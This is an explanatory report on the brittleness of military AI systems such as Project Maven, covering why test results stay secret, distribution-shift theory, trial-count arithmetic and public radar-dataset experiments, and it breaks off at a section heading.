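# Brittleness of military AI systems and how to judge their reliability without public test data

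## What brittleness means and why military test results are secret

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to find targets in imagery, steer drones and missiles, rank targets for attack and draft plans. Many of these systems perform well in the conditions their makers expected and much worse when the sensor, terrain or enemy's behaviour changes. Engineers call this weakness brittleness. Testers may know a good deal about how brittle a system is, but governments publish few test results, so legislators, journalists and researchers have to judge reliability from other evidence.

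### Brittleness, unreliability and misuse

Missy Cummings, a researcher and former US Navy aviator, wrote in *The Surprising Brittleness of AI* (2020) that an algorithm is brittle when it "cannot generalize or adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions". Her examples come from driverless cars, whose vision software loses the lane when snow covers part of the markings, or fails to recognise a road sign behind a branch. The software has learned from tens of thousands of similar images that certain mathematical relationships go with a certain label, and those relationships no longer hold in the altered picture. *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021), a longer version of her argument, adds that people fill such gaps from context and expectation, which machine learning could not do. Newer models use context far better than those of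 2021, so that explanation has dated, but her definition does not depend on it.

The definition is flawed because it is all-or-nothing, and every machine fails under some conditions. For judging military systems, it helps to treat brittleness as a matter of degree, measured by how sharply a system's performance drops when conditions differ from those its makers built and tested it for. Showing that a system is brittle requires naming two sets of operating conditions (sensor, viewing angle, weather, terrain, target types, enemy behaviour) and measuring the drop between them. The drop may come from distribution shift, a difference between the data in training or testing and the data in use. An opponent may also cause it on purpose with an adversarial input, like the four stickers that led software to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

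A system that often errs in the conditions it was made for is unreliable rather than brittle. The two faults are hard to tell apart from outside. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by applying AI to drone video, sent its first algorithms to Somalia. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's history of the programme, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. The model could have been weak, or it could have been decent but given footage unlike its training data. Nobody can tell which without a score from the conditions it was trained for. The distinction matters to a commander, who can plan around a steady error rate. Mechanical systems usually fail in predictable and repeatable ways, as *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) points out,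 whereas a target-recognition model may excel in clear weather and fail in fog, with little to show beforehand which conditions will make it fail.

People can also misuse a system that works. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, describes a 2019 night raid by US special forces on the Islamic State leader's compound in Syria. Maven picked out a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers driving home, but the US military rejected his claim. If he was right, the software detected the vehicle correctly and people misjudged what it meant. Outdated information can do similar damage, and officials have blamed it for the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

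### Four kinds of system

Target recognition software detects and classifies military objects in sensor data such as drone video, satellite pictures or radar. It is appealing because there is more imagery than analysts can review. An executive of the satellite company Maxar estimated in 2022 that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the firm's imagery, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Recognition models review the imagery first and draw a yellow box around each potential target, which an analyst can then accept or reject.

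Guidance software runs aboard a drone or missile and steers it towards a place or an object. In more autonomous designs, it also chooses the object. Kraus mentions an American project for an aerial drone that selects and fires at targets at sea, and another that let more than 30 boats communicate autonomously. An analyst can delete a wrong box on a screen, but when a weapon selects its own target, there may be nobody able to correct a mistake.

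Decision-support systems gather intelligence and propose targets or plans to the people who decide. The best known is Maven Smart System, which Palantir built out of the original Maven effort. In 2024 it drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East. A user can select a target that the recognition software has found, compare the aircraft or missiles available by time, distance and fuel, and order the strike from the same screen. An error in any of the sources can therefore get far through this process before a person sees it. CSIS judges that the system speeds up decisions without loss of rigour, but gives no error rates to support this.

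The newest addition is large language models, programs that produce text in answer to written requests. Inside Maven they summarise intelligence reports, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. Some work as agents, taking a series of steps on a user's behalf. Anthropic's Claude was the first model used in this role. After a dispute with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use, the Pentagon increased the number of companies cleared to supply such models to its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026) in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. Language models typically fail by making plausible but false statements, which are harder to spot than a yellow detection box around an empty field.

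### How testers score a system

A machine-learning system learns from training data and is then scored on test data, and the value of the score depends heavily on where the test data came from. Under the Department of Defense's rules for operational testing of AI, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the ordinary test set may come from the same population as the training set, and developers have access to it. The manual also calls for an independent test set, which developers never see and which includes examples unlike those in training. A system can do very well on the ordinary set and still be severely brittle, so a published score means little unless readers know which set produced it.

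The basic scores for target recognition come from counting. In an invented example, software examines 10,000 objects in satellite images, and 100 of them are missile launchers.

| | Software flags it | Software passes over it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher | 90 (hits) | 10 (misses) | 100 |
| Anything else | 198 (false alarms) | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of real targets that the system finds, here 90 of 100, or 90 per cent. Precision is the share of its detections that are real targets, here 90 of 288, or 31 per cent. Overall accuracy is the share of all objects that the software sorts correctly, here 98 per cent. That figure is misleading, because software that never flagged anything would score 99 per cent.

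Precision is low because launchers are rare. The base rate, the share of all objects examined that are real targets, is 1 per cent, and the 2 per cent of other objects that set off a false alarm outnumber the hits. In general:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

In an area where launchers make up 20 per cent of the objects, the same software's precision rises to 92 per cent. A maker who tests on images crowded with targets can therefore truthfully report a higher precision than anyone will see on a patrol over mostly empty country. Strictly speaking, this isn't brittleness, since the software treats each object as it did before, but it makes little difference to the analyst who has to sift through the false alarms.

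Recognition software usually attaches a confidence to each detection. Calibration is the agreement between that stated confidence and how often the system is right: of all detections marked 90 per cent, about nine in ten should be real. Users lean on the number because they can't check everything themselves. An Air Force general, Daniel Simpson, gave an example of how badly it can mislead, which Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. After a change of sensor and viewing angle, an experimental program was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time while its stated confidence was 90 per cent. Simpson found the misplaced confidence more worrying than the errors. (He did not specify whether the 25 per cent was recall, precision or something else, a common trouble with figures that officials mention in passing.)

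None of this applies neatly to language models that draft plans, because there is no agreed set of correct answers to score a plan against. The Pentagon's manual excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature.

### Developmental and operational testing

*Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, describes the two main kinds of testing the US military uses. Contractors and government engineers carry out developmental testing while the design can still change, to find faults and check the system against its specifications. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees it. Only the government conducts operational testing, in which the armed services' test organisations, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command, have ordinary military users operate the system in realistic conditions to learn whether it works in its mission.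 The operational test office, formally the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees this work and reports to Congress, though with fewer staff since the Secretary of Defense ordered cuts in May 2025.

A system can pass developmental tests and fail operational ones without any mistake by the testers. Recognition software may meet its specification on recorded imagery and then do poorly on a live feed watched by a busy crew. Operational tests are therefore the better guide to brittleness, but only if testers vary the conditions, and they can't test every condition. The Department of Defense's developmental test office acknowledges on its web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, that small changes in input can produce chaotic changes in output, and that no theory yet allows testers to infer what a model will do under conditions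 between those they have tested. The office has no formally approved policy for testing AI and for now refers readers to the department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025).

A January 2026 Pentagon strategy requires the department to adopt frontier models, the most capable language models on the market, within 30 days of their release. Kane and Chaudhry doubt that the department has the staff or facilities to evaluate them in that time.

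### Why the results stay hidden

Much of the secrecy comes from classification, the legal restriction on information whose release could harm national security. Maven Smart System runs on classified networks, and the programme's budget is also classified. A test report that contains nothing classified can still be kept from the public if it is marked as controlled unclassified information, a category for material that law or policy keeps from general release.

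Companies also keep information secret. The developmental test office says it works with contractors to streamline testing while protecting their intellectual property, and CSIS had to use unpublished Palantir documents just to describe what Maven Smart System does.

The Pentagon has also given information about Project Maven special protection from disclosure. In 2018 a reporter requested records of Google's early work on Maven under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request US government records, subject to exemptions. The Intercept (2019) reported that the Pentagon found about 5,000 pages and released none. It said the Pentagon cited trade secrets among other grounds, but relied mainly on a December 2018 ruling by Lisa Hershman, an acting senior official, that information about Maven counts as "critical infrastructure security information". *Determination of the Chief Management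 Officer* (Hershman, 2018) lists algorithm testing, performance metrics and "relative weaknesses" among the exempt material. Hershman argued that an adversary could use such material to learn the Pentagon's capabilities and vulnerabilities, and then damage operations and endanger lives.

The worry is reasonable, because a list of the conditions in which a system fails is close to a set of instructions for defeating it. But the Pentagon's ruling covers far more than that. Steven Aftergood, who directed a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, doubted that all 5,000 pages were unfit for release. In the reporter's lawsuit, *Biddle v. Department of Defense* (2024), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia observed that an "approach" to developing AI is not usually infrastructure. He also noted that the statute protects information about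 vulnerabilities, whereas the Pentagon had also invoked capabilities. He found the Pentagon's justification too thin to rule on and invited it to submit a better one instead of ordering the pages released.

### The scale of use in Iran

The US campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, has made the missing test results matter much more. American forces used Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the system existed, according to CSIS. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, put the total at 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day (Breaking Defense, *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*). Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) gives a White House count that includes more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air defence targets. Traffic through Maven's language models peaked at around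 20 billion tokens (fragments of text) in a day.

These are all measures of activity, and it isn't clear how much of the activity to credit to software. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritise the first day's thousand or so targets. Stanley said more vaguely that the operation "leveraged" Maven to conduct strikes, and the Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples. It has not disclosed how many targets the software found before any analyst did, or how many of its detections analysts threw out. At this volume, each percentage point of mistaken identity remaining after human review would mean 130 wrong targets.

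Shabibi found no evidence that Maven's introduction made targeting more accurate or reduced harm to civilians, but the test results are withheld, so the public can't tell whether the system helped. The military has meanwhile kept expanding its use. By September, every US combatant command, the headquarters that run operations by region or function, was using Maven, and Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) describes its spread into logistics and budgeting. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, sees the main danger in what happens after a strike. He told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that if nobody assesses the results, a military cannot tell whether its AI tools are making things better or worse.

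## Theory: why a good test score may not hold in war

Statistical theory guarantees that a system's score on a large test sample will be close to its performance in use if testers draw the examples at random from the same source as the objects the system will later meet. The guarantee no longer holds when the source changes, and a war can change it in several ways at once. Outsiders can't use theory to calculate a secret system's error rate, but it helps them work out what a score doesn't establish and how many trials the maker would need to support a claim.

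### Four forms of distribution shift

Researchers have used many overlapping names for distribution shift. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) sorts them by whether the change is in the inputs (here, pictures), the labels (launcher, lorry) or the link between the two.

With changed inputs, or covariate shift, the pictures look different but each would still deserve the label it would have had before. Browne and Bailey give the example of a vision model that trained mostly on desert and then has to work in jungle. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter on testing AI for the US Air Force, mentions a model with no training data from below-freezing weather. It also lists duller causes, such as dirt on a sensor or an update to the sensor's software. (Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve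 the term for problems in which the input causes the label, and a tank causes its picture rather than the reverse. Later writers mostly ignore the restriction. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) applies the term to a vision model that trained on daytime images and works at night.)

A change in base rates, also called prior probability shift or label shift, means that tanks look the same but become more or less common. For example, an army might train its software on a border crowded with armoured vehicles and then fly it over a rear area where nearly every vehicle belongs to a farmer.

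Changed meaning, or concept shift, occurs when the right answer for the same picture changes. Many armies use the Soviet-designed T-72 tank. A model that learned to label every T-72 as hostile in one war would mislabel an ally's T-72s in the next, however sharp the picture.

Finally, an enemy can choose the inputs. Moreno-Torres and colleagues write that an adversary can introduce "any possible kind of dataset shift". Camouflage changes the inputs, a field of decoys changes the base rate, and moving a headquarters into delivery vans changes how likely a delivery van is to be military. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) lists the same four forms and separates this one because it is deliberate.

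It is often hard to tell from the data which form has occurred. Suppose a unit moves and its software starts to report twice as many launchers. There may be more launchers, or the local water tankers may look like launchers. Tasche (2023) explains that nobody can tell which from unlabelled data alone, because different combinations of base rate and appearance can produce the same stream of pictures. Somebody has to find out what the objects were, or assume that either the base rate or the appearance stayed fixed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues (2012) considered the case where both change at once impossible to solve. Their judgement is from 2012, but better software doesn't remove the problem Tasche describes, because the data lack the necessary information.

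### A limit on the error in a new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a standard result about how much worse a model can get. For a model that sorts objects into two classes, and leaving out a small correction for sampling error:

error in the new setting ≤ error in the old setting + distance between the settings + error of the best single model for both

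The error in the old setting is the ordinary test result, so 98 per cent accuracy means an error of 0.02.

The distance between the old and new settings depends on the type of model. Any two models of that type disagree at some rate in each setting, and the distance is the largest change in that rate for any pair. It runs from 0 to 1. Testers can approximate it without labels by training a classifier to tell old pictures from new ones. If the classifier can't tell them apart, the settings are close.

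The last term is the lowest sum of errors in the two settings that any single model can achieve. It is large when the correct answers in the two settings contradict each other, as with the T-72s. Ben-David and colleagues note that training only on the old setting is then hopeless.

The bound holds because, in the new setting, the model in use can be wrong only where the best joint model is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement in the new setting is at most their rate in the old setting plus the distance. In the old setting, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their error rates.

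Suppose the old error is 0.02, the distance is 0.05 and the joint error is 0.03. The new error can then be at most 10 per cent. If the distance is 0.6 instead, the limit rises to 65 per cent, and the true error could be anywhere from almost zero up to that limit. Because the bound gives only the maximum possible error, a large value doesn't show that a system will fail.

Both added terms depend on the new setting, which is a problem for military use. Estimating the distance requires pictures from that setting, and checking the joint error requires pictures with correct labels. Before a war starts, neither may be available. Ben-David and colleagues can treat the joint error as small because they have in mind tasks like filtering a new user's email, where people mostly agree about what is spam. In war the joint error may not be small, because the enemy can change what a launcher looks like.

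The bound also concerns overall error, which is as poor a guide as overall accuracy when targets are rare.

Some versions of the bound replace the joint error with the difference between the correct labels in the two settings. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, showed that this difference has no definite value where the inputs don't overlap, because the old data cannot determine how the old rule would have labelled a picture they did not contain. Their own bound avoids this problem by comparing each new input with similar old ones, and it can be estimated from samples. They tried it on a contest to predict enzyme stability, training a model on 60 enzyme families and testing it on 120 others, and the bound followed the actual errors closely. On a harder image task it was much looser, though it still rose and fell with the error. Because the method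 needs labelled samples from the new setting, an armed force could use it to diagnose a problem some weeks into a campaign but would get little from it beforehand.

### Rare targets

A change in base rates can make a system nearly useless even if every picture looks the same as in testing. Suppose software that detects 90 per cent of targets and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of other objects examines 10,000 objects in each of two places.

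| | One object in ten is a target | One object in a thousand is a target |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 1,000 | 10 |
| Hits | 900 | 9 |
| False alarms | 90 | about 100 |
| Precision | 91% | 8% |

To regain 91 per cent precision at the second location, the maker would have to cut the false-alarm rate from one in 100 to about one in 11,000.

Stated confidence goes wrong in the same way. Suppose one object in ten is a target, and detections marked 90 per cent are right nine times in ten. If only one object in a thousand is a target, an identical detection has about a 7.5 per cent chance of being right, according to Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. The software will still show 90 per cent unless someone corrects it for the new base rate, which is often unknown.

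Users can set a stricter threshold, so that the software flags only what it scores highly. This reduces both false alarms and recall. The National Academies point out that the right balance depends on the mission, since high precision may suit finding and striking targets while high recall may suit surveillance. A single published pair of recall and precision figures is therefore hard to interpret without the threshold and the base rate.

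### Why equal scores can hide different models

A model can also reach a high score for the wrong reasons. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. The researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned only their positions.

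They also describe a program that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and to base its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was there. Military software could fail in the same way. If most training pictures of an air-defence launcher show it on a prepared site, the software may owe much of its score to the concrete and access tracks, and may miss a launcher parked in a wood. A test set with the same prepared sites can't reveal the problem.

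In cases like these, learning the wrong rule improves a model's score on the training data, so every model trained on them would probably share the fault. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a different problem, which they call underspecification. Several rules often fit the training data equally well, and which one a model learns then depends on chance. They trained the same image classifier 50 times, changing only the random starting values. On the standard test the 50 copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.1 percentage points. On severely pixelated versions of the pictures they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the standard test was almost no help in predicting its score on the pixelated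 pictures.

That spread is small compared with the effect of pixelation, which lowered the average copy's score by 56 points, while luck moved the result by only a few. Another experiment by D'Amour and colleagues is more worrying for anyone who relies on a model's stated confidence. They trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina and compared the calibration of two of them, meaning how well each copy's confidence matched its accuracy. Calibration was nearly identical for the four types of camera in the training data but markedly different for a fifth type that neither copy had seen. Tests on the four familiar types would not have shown which copy to trust on the fifth.

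When a maker retrains a target-recognition model and reports that its test score is unchanged, the old version's results in fog or with another sensor may not hold for the new version.

### How many trials a claim needs

Even if the test conditions match the war exactly, a short test can't show that a system is highly reliable. If a system fails with probability p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the upper limit on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence, which is about 3/n. Thirty flawless trials are therefore compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10 per cent.

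Showing 99 per cent reliability with 95 per cent confidence takes 299 trials without a failure, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to 473.

These totals apply to a single set of operating conditions. Three sensors, four terrains, four kinds of weather and five target types make 240 combinations, and running 299 trials of each would take 71,760 trials. Testers can pool the combinations and run far fewer trials, but then they can only make a claim about the average. Failing every trial in one of the 240 combinations would lower that average by less than half a percentage point. The trials must also be independent, and 300 frames from one video of one tank are closer to one trial than to 300.

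Makers of conventional weapons can often manage with fewer trials because physics lets them infer how a missile will behave at temperatures between two they have tested. The Pentagon's developmental test office admits that it has no such theory for AI, so testers can't rely on this kind of inference to the same degree. Browne and Bailey expect that an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties or test cases where safety is at stake. They also note that simulation makes such numbers more feasible. Software can score 70,000 stored pictures quickly, but testers must first obtain the pictures, and simulated ones introduce their own distribution shift. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which deals with defence systems, acknowledges that testers may need more data than anyone can feasibly collect.

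Language models that work as agents add another source of variation, because they may succeed at a task on one run and fail at the same task on the next. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) therefore calls single runs an unreliable measure of how much an agent varies. It proposes repeating each task with the same model, tools and starting memory, and warns that a good overall success rate can hide severe instability on particular tasks.

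### What war adds

Distribution shift also occurs in medicine and driving, but it is worse in war. An army can photograph its own tanks from every angle in every season, but it may have only a handful of satellite pictures of an enemy's newest launcher, and none from the place where the fighting breaks out. It would help if software could recognise unfamiliar input and hand it to a person, but the National Academies concluded in 2023 that models can't do this robustly.

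An opponent who adapts causes a deeper problem, because average reliability under randomly chosen conditions is a poor guide to reliability under conditions an enemy has picked. Suppose software fails in 1 per cent of trials, always because of one kind of netting draped over a vehicle. Its measured reliability is 99 per cent. An enemy who discovers the weakness can cover as many vehicles as he has netting for, and the failure rate will rise accordingly.

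The National Academies found that most published attacks exploiting such weaknesses assume free access to the model. They thought an enemy was unlikely to have that access to Air Force systems with ordinary protections. Camouflage needs no access, however, and an attack developed on a public model sometimes works on a hidden one. Defences designed around known attacks did not stop new ones. But the enemy may never see whether the software was fooled, and a launcher hidden under a net has to come out to fire.

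The defender can adapt as well, by retraining on data from the war. The theory supports this, since Ben-David and colleagues show that the distance between the two settings matters less as training gives more weight to labelled examples from the new one. For an army with good access to the battlefield, retraining may be the best remedy available. But the data includes whatever the enemy chose to display, and the National Academies warn that he can use this to steer a retrained model in his favour. Each retraining also produces a new copy of the model, with the uncertainty that D'Amour and colleagues found.

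### Does scale solve the problem?

Many AI developers would answer that brittleness is mostly a fault of small models with narrow training, and they have good evidence. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger model, first trained on a much bigger collection of pictures. It scored 86.2 per cent on the standard test and 55.5 per cent on the pixelated pictures, so the drop shrank from 56 points to 31. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and captions from the web, did unusually well on unfamiliar kinds of picture. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) cites an experiment in which CLIP remained robust even when researchers removed the training images that resembled the test images, which suggests that it had not done well simply because it had seen similar pictures before.

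*LAION-C* (2025) introduced six new image distortions because the training data of web-scale models may already have included those used in older tests. The new distortions were hard for the models of the time, but the best models matched or beat the best human observers. We therefore can't assume that a modern vision model will fail whenever an image looks unusual.

The gains seem to depend on what the training data contained. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) trained CLIP models on different portions of a dataset. Their robustness on sketches and other artistic styles varied greatly with the portion used, but their robustness on natural photographs hardly changed. This is consistent with the removal experiment if near-copies matter little but some exposure to the general style matters a lot. The web has many photographs of tanks, far fewer thermal or radar images, and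 no images of weapons that nobody has photographed.

Large models also rely on shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models on 124 misleading patterns and found that even the best often relied on them. Those models are now old, but *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compared 194 models and found results consistent with this. Models trained on more data tended to be more resistant to misleading cues, but the correlation fell from 0.59 to 0.41 as the cues grew stronger. At equal scale, carefully selected data raised accuracy on the hardest group of images by up to 25 per cent. A military buyer therefore has at least as much reason to examine how the training data was chosen as how much was used.

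A large model may also lose robustness when it is adapted for military use. Makers commonly fine-tune a general model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) reports that OpenAI's CLIP averaged 41.4 per cent on a group of shifted tests before fine-tuning and 3.9 per cent after it. Its score on the standard test also fell from 60.2 to 5.7 per cent, so the model had lost general skills as well as robustness. Another model lost only about ten points on the shifted tests. The damage was worse when the fine-tuning dataset was small.

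Gentler methods can avoid this. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) compared a small purpose-built network with DINOv2, a large general vision model adapted to the same images by training a small number of added weights. With enough data, the small network caught up on familiar images but stayed behind on unfamiliar ones, and five attempts to configure it better didn't close the gap. So a supplier's claim that a product is built on a robust general model is relevant, but the evidence has to come from tests of the finished product.

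Scale helps most with shift in the inputs. It helps with rare targets only as far as it lowers the false-alarm rate. When the meaning of an input changes, recent language models have an advantage, because a user can tell them that the ally in this war also drives T-72s. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes this ability to learn from instructions as both a tool against shift and a new risk, since the instructions and goals can also change. It recommends continuous monitoring over a single certificate.

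Kriuk argues that a larger system stays brittle, though perhaps "in fewer places or less visibly". Whatever the size of the model, ruling out a failure rate above one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a failure in each set of conditions. Theory can't settle how much of the robustness that models gain from web photographs carries over to radar and aerial imagery, so researchers have to measure it on those kinds of images.

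## Experiments on public data that resembles military data

Measuring brittleness openly requires correctly labelled images, which armed forces rarely publish. Researchers therefore use proxy data, meaning public data that resembles military data closely enough to stand in for it. Much of it consists of radar images of parked vehicles. The experiments broadly agree that changes in location or viewing angle do the most damage. They can reduce a classifier's accuracy from above 90 per cent to below 30, while a new radar frequency lowers accuracy far less.

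### The main data sets

Synthetic aperture radar builds an image by sending pulses from a moving aircraft, drone or satellite and combining the echoes. It works at night and through cloud, but the images are grainy. A vehicle's appearance also changes with the viewing angle, the ground beneath it and details such as the direction of its turret.

The best-known public set is MSTAR, which the US military released in the 1990s. Its standard version contains radar images of ten types of vehicle, nine of them Soviet-designed, including the T-72 and T-62 tanks. Networks train on 3,671 images taken at a depression angle (the radar's angle below the horizontal) of 17° and are tested on 3,203 images taken at 15°. Modern networks score about 99 per cent. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, found that more than half of studies of radar target recognition still relied on MSTAR, although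 most of its public images come from a single grassy site.

SAMPLE pairs 1,345 real radar images of ten military vehicles with simulated images of the same vehicles. The images cover only 70 of the 360 degrees around a vehicle, and SAMPLE's makers used detailed knowledge of the real vehicles to make the simulations match.

Liu and colleagues, most of them at China's National University of Defense Technology, built ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR. They used a drone-mounted radar to record 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene, at four depression angles and in two frequency bands. The project took nearly two years, which helps explain why so few such datasets exist. Liu and colleagues report 194,324 images, but *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) points out that this total counts every image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems.

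Other datasets cover other sensors. UNICORNv2 contains matching optical and radar images of vehicles, taken from an aircraft over Dayton, Ohio. Anti-UAV410 and CST Anti-UAV are collections of infrared video of small drones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) reports that the best tracking software scores 68 per cent on Anti-UAV410 and 36 per cent on CST Anti-UAV, which has smaller drones and busier backgrounds. For satellite imagery, researchers mostly use civilian land-use datasets. *Probing Geospatial SSL Representations with Environmental Signals* (2026) describes a newer collection, EarthShift, which pairs data from different regions, sensors and dates so that researchers can measure the effect of each change.

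### Which changes hurt most

Liu and colleagues trained ten networks on ATRNet-STAR and tested them under conditions missing from the training data. The table gives the accuracy of two of the best. ConvNeXt is a general image network that was first trained on photographs, and SARATR-X was first trained on about 180,000 radar images.

| Change between training and test | ConvNeXt | SARATR-X |
|---|---|---|
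| None | 96.0% | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 88.4% | 89.2% |
| Polarisation (orientation of the radar waves) | 83.1% | 84.6% |
| Depression angle, from 15° to 30°, 45° and 60° | 43.1% | 39.9% |
| Direction the vehicle faces | 21.1% | 26.4% |
| Scene, from open ground to city, factory and woodland | 16.5% | 19.5% |

The first row is an unfair baseline because its networks trained on 68,000 images, while the others trained on between 18,600 and 27,700. A better comparison is a test in which the networks trained on 18,071 images from mixed conditions, with MSTAR's vehicles added. In that test, ConvNeXt scored 81.6 per cent and SARATR-X 85.2. Compared with those figures, a new band or polarisation lowered scores little or not at all, while a new angle or scene lowered them a great deal. All ten networks did better with a new band or polarisation than with any change of angle or scene.

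Shaya isolated the effect of depression angle by training every network on the same number of images, 230 per vehicle type. Networks trained on images from a single angle scored 83 to 89 per cent at that angle. Average accuracy fell to 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15° from the test angle, 39 per cent at 30° and 26 per cent at 45°. Random guessing would score 2.5 per cent. Spreading the 230 images over two or three angles didn't help, though more images at each angle might. The standard MSTAR test has a gap of only 2°, so 99 per cent accuracy on it is almost no evidence of how well a network would handle larger gaps.

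An army may have plenty of reference images for most vehicles but only a few views of a new one. Shaya simulated this by giving a network images of 30 vehicle types at both 15° and 60°, and of ten others at 15° only. At 60°, the network identified those ten types correctly 9 per cent of the time. Networks given no 60° images of any type had scored 22 per cent, so adding 60° images of some types made recognition of the others worse. The network labelled 90 per cent of the 60° images of the ten types as one of the other 30, apparently because it had learned to associate a steep view with those 30. It scored 69 per cent on the 30 types at 60°, so a user who tested only those types would not have noticed the problem. Operators normally know the radar's angle, and Shaya suggests that software should refer an image to an analyst when a candidate vehicle has no reference image from a similar angle.

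### Recognising the field instead of the vehicle

One reason for the large drop in new scenes is that radar classifiers learn the ground around a vehicle as well as the vehicle. This is an example of the shortcut learning described earlier.

Shaya showed that a network can often identify a vehicle from the surrounding ground alone. He blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128 by 128 MSTAR image, in both training and testing, which left a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The network named the missing vehicle correctly 73 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for guessing. On the standard ATRNet-STAR test, a network given images without the vehicles scored 63 per cent, against 2.5 per cent for guessing. The position of the blank square doesn't explain this score, since a network given only the position scored 5 per cent.

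Radar researchers have known about the problem in MSTAR for two decades. Shaya credits Schumacher and colleagues, who reported in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods were using ground clutter common to the training and test images. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, traced it to similarities between the two sets of images in ground texture and in the contrast between vehicle and ground. The details of the collection are not public, so it is unclear why each type of vehicle came with recognisable ground.

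The shortcut inflates scores because the test images contain the same useful ground as the training images. A network can use that ground to classify a vehicle it would otherwise get wrong, but the same ground won't be there in a war. The 73 per cent scored with the vehicle blanked out shows that the ground alone is enough for a high score, but not how much an ordinary network uses it. A network that received only the vehicle and a little ground around it scored 98.5 per cent, so the ground doesn't necessarily contribute 73 points of an ordinary network's 99.

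Testing networks in scenes unlike those they were trained on provides better evidence. Shaya trained networks with vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, then tested them in city, factory and woodland scenes.

| Part of the image provided | Familiar scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle and nearby ground | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

In new scenes, networks did better without most of the background, so the ordinary network must have been using it. But removing it recovered only 8 of the 74 points lost. The background's true share of the drop may be larger, because the square that Shaya kept was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle only 45, which left some ground in view, but much of the drop probably has other causes. Liu and colleagues point out that buildings can block the radar's view of a vehicle and that echoes from nearby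 trees can overlap with the vehicle's own.

Network design can help somewhat. HDANet, which also learns to separate the vehicle from its surroundings, scored highest in Liu and colleagues' scene test, with 34 per cent overall. It scored 28 per cent in woodland, where seven of the other nine networks scored below 7 per cent.

### Training on simulated images

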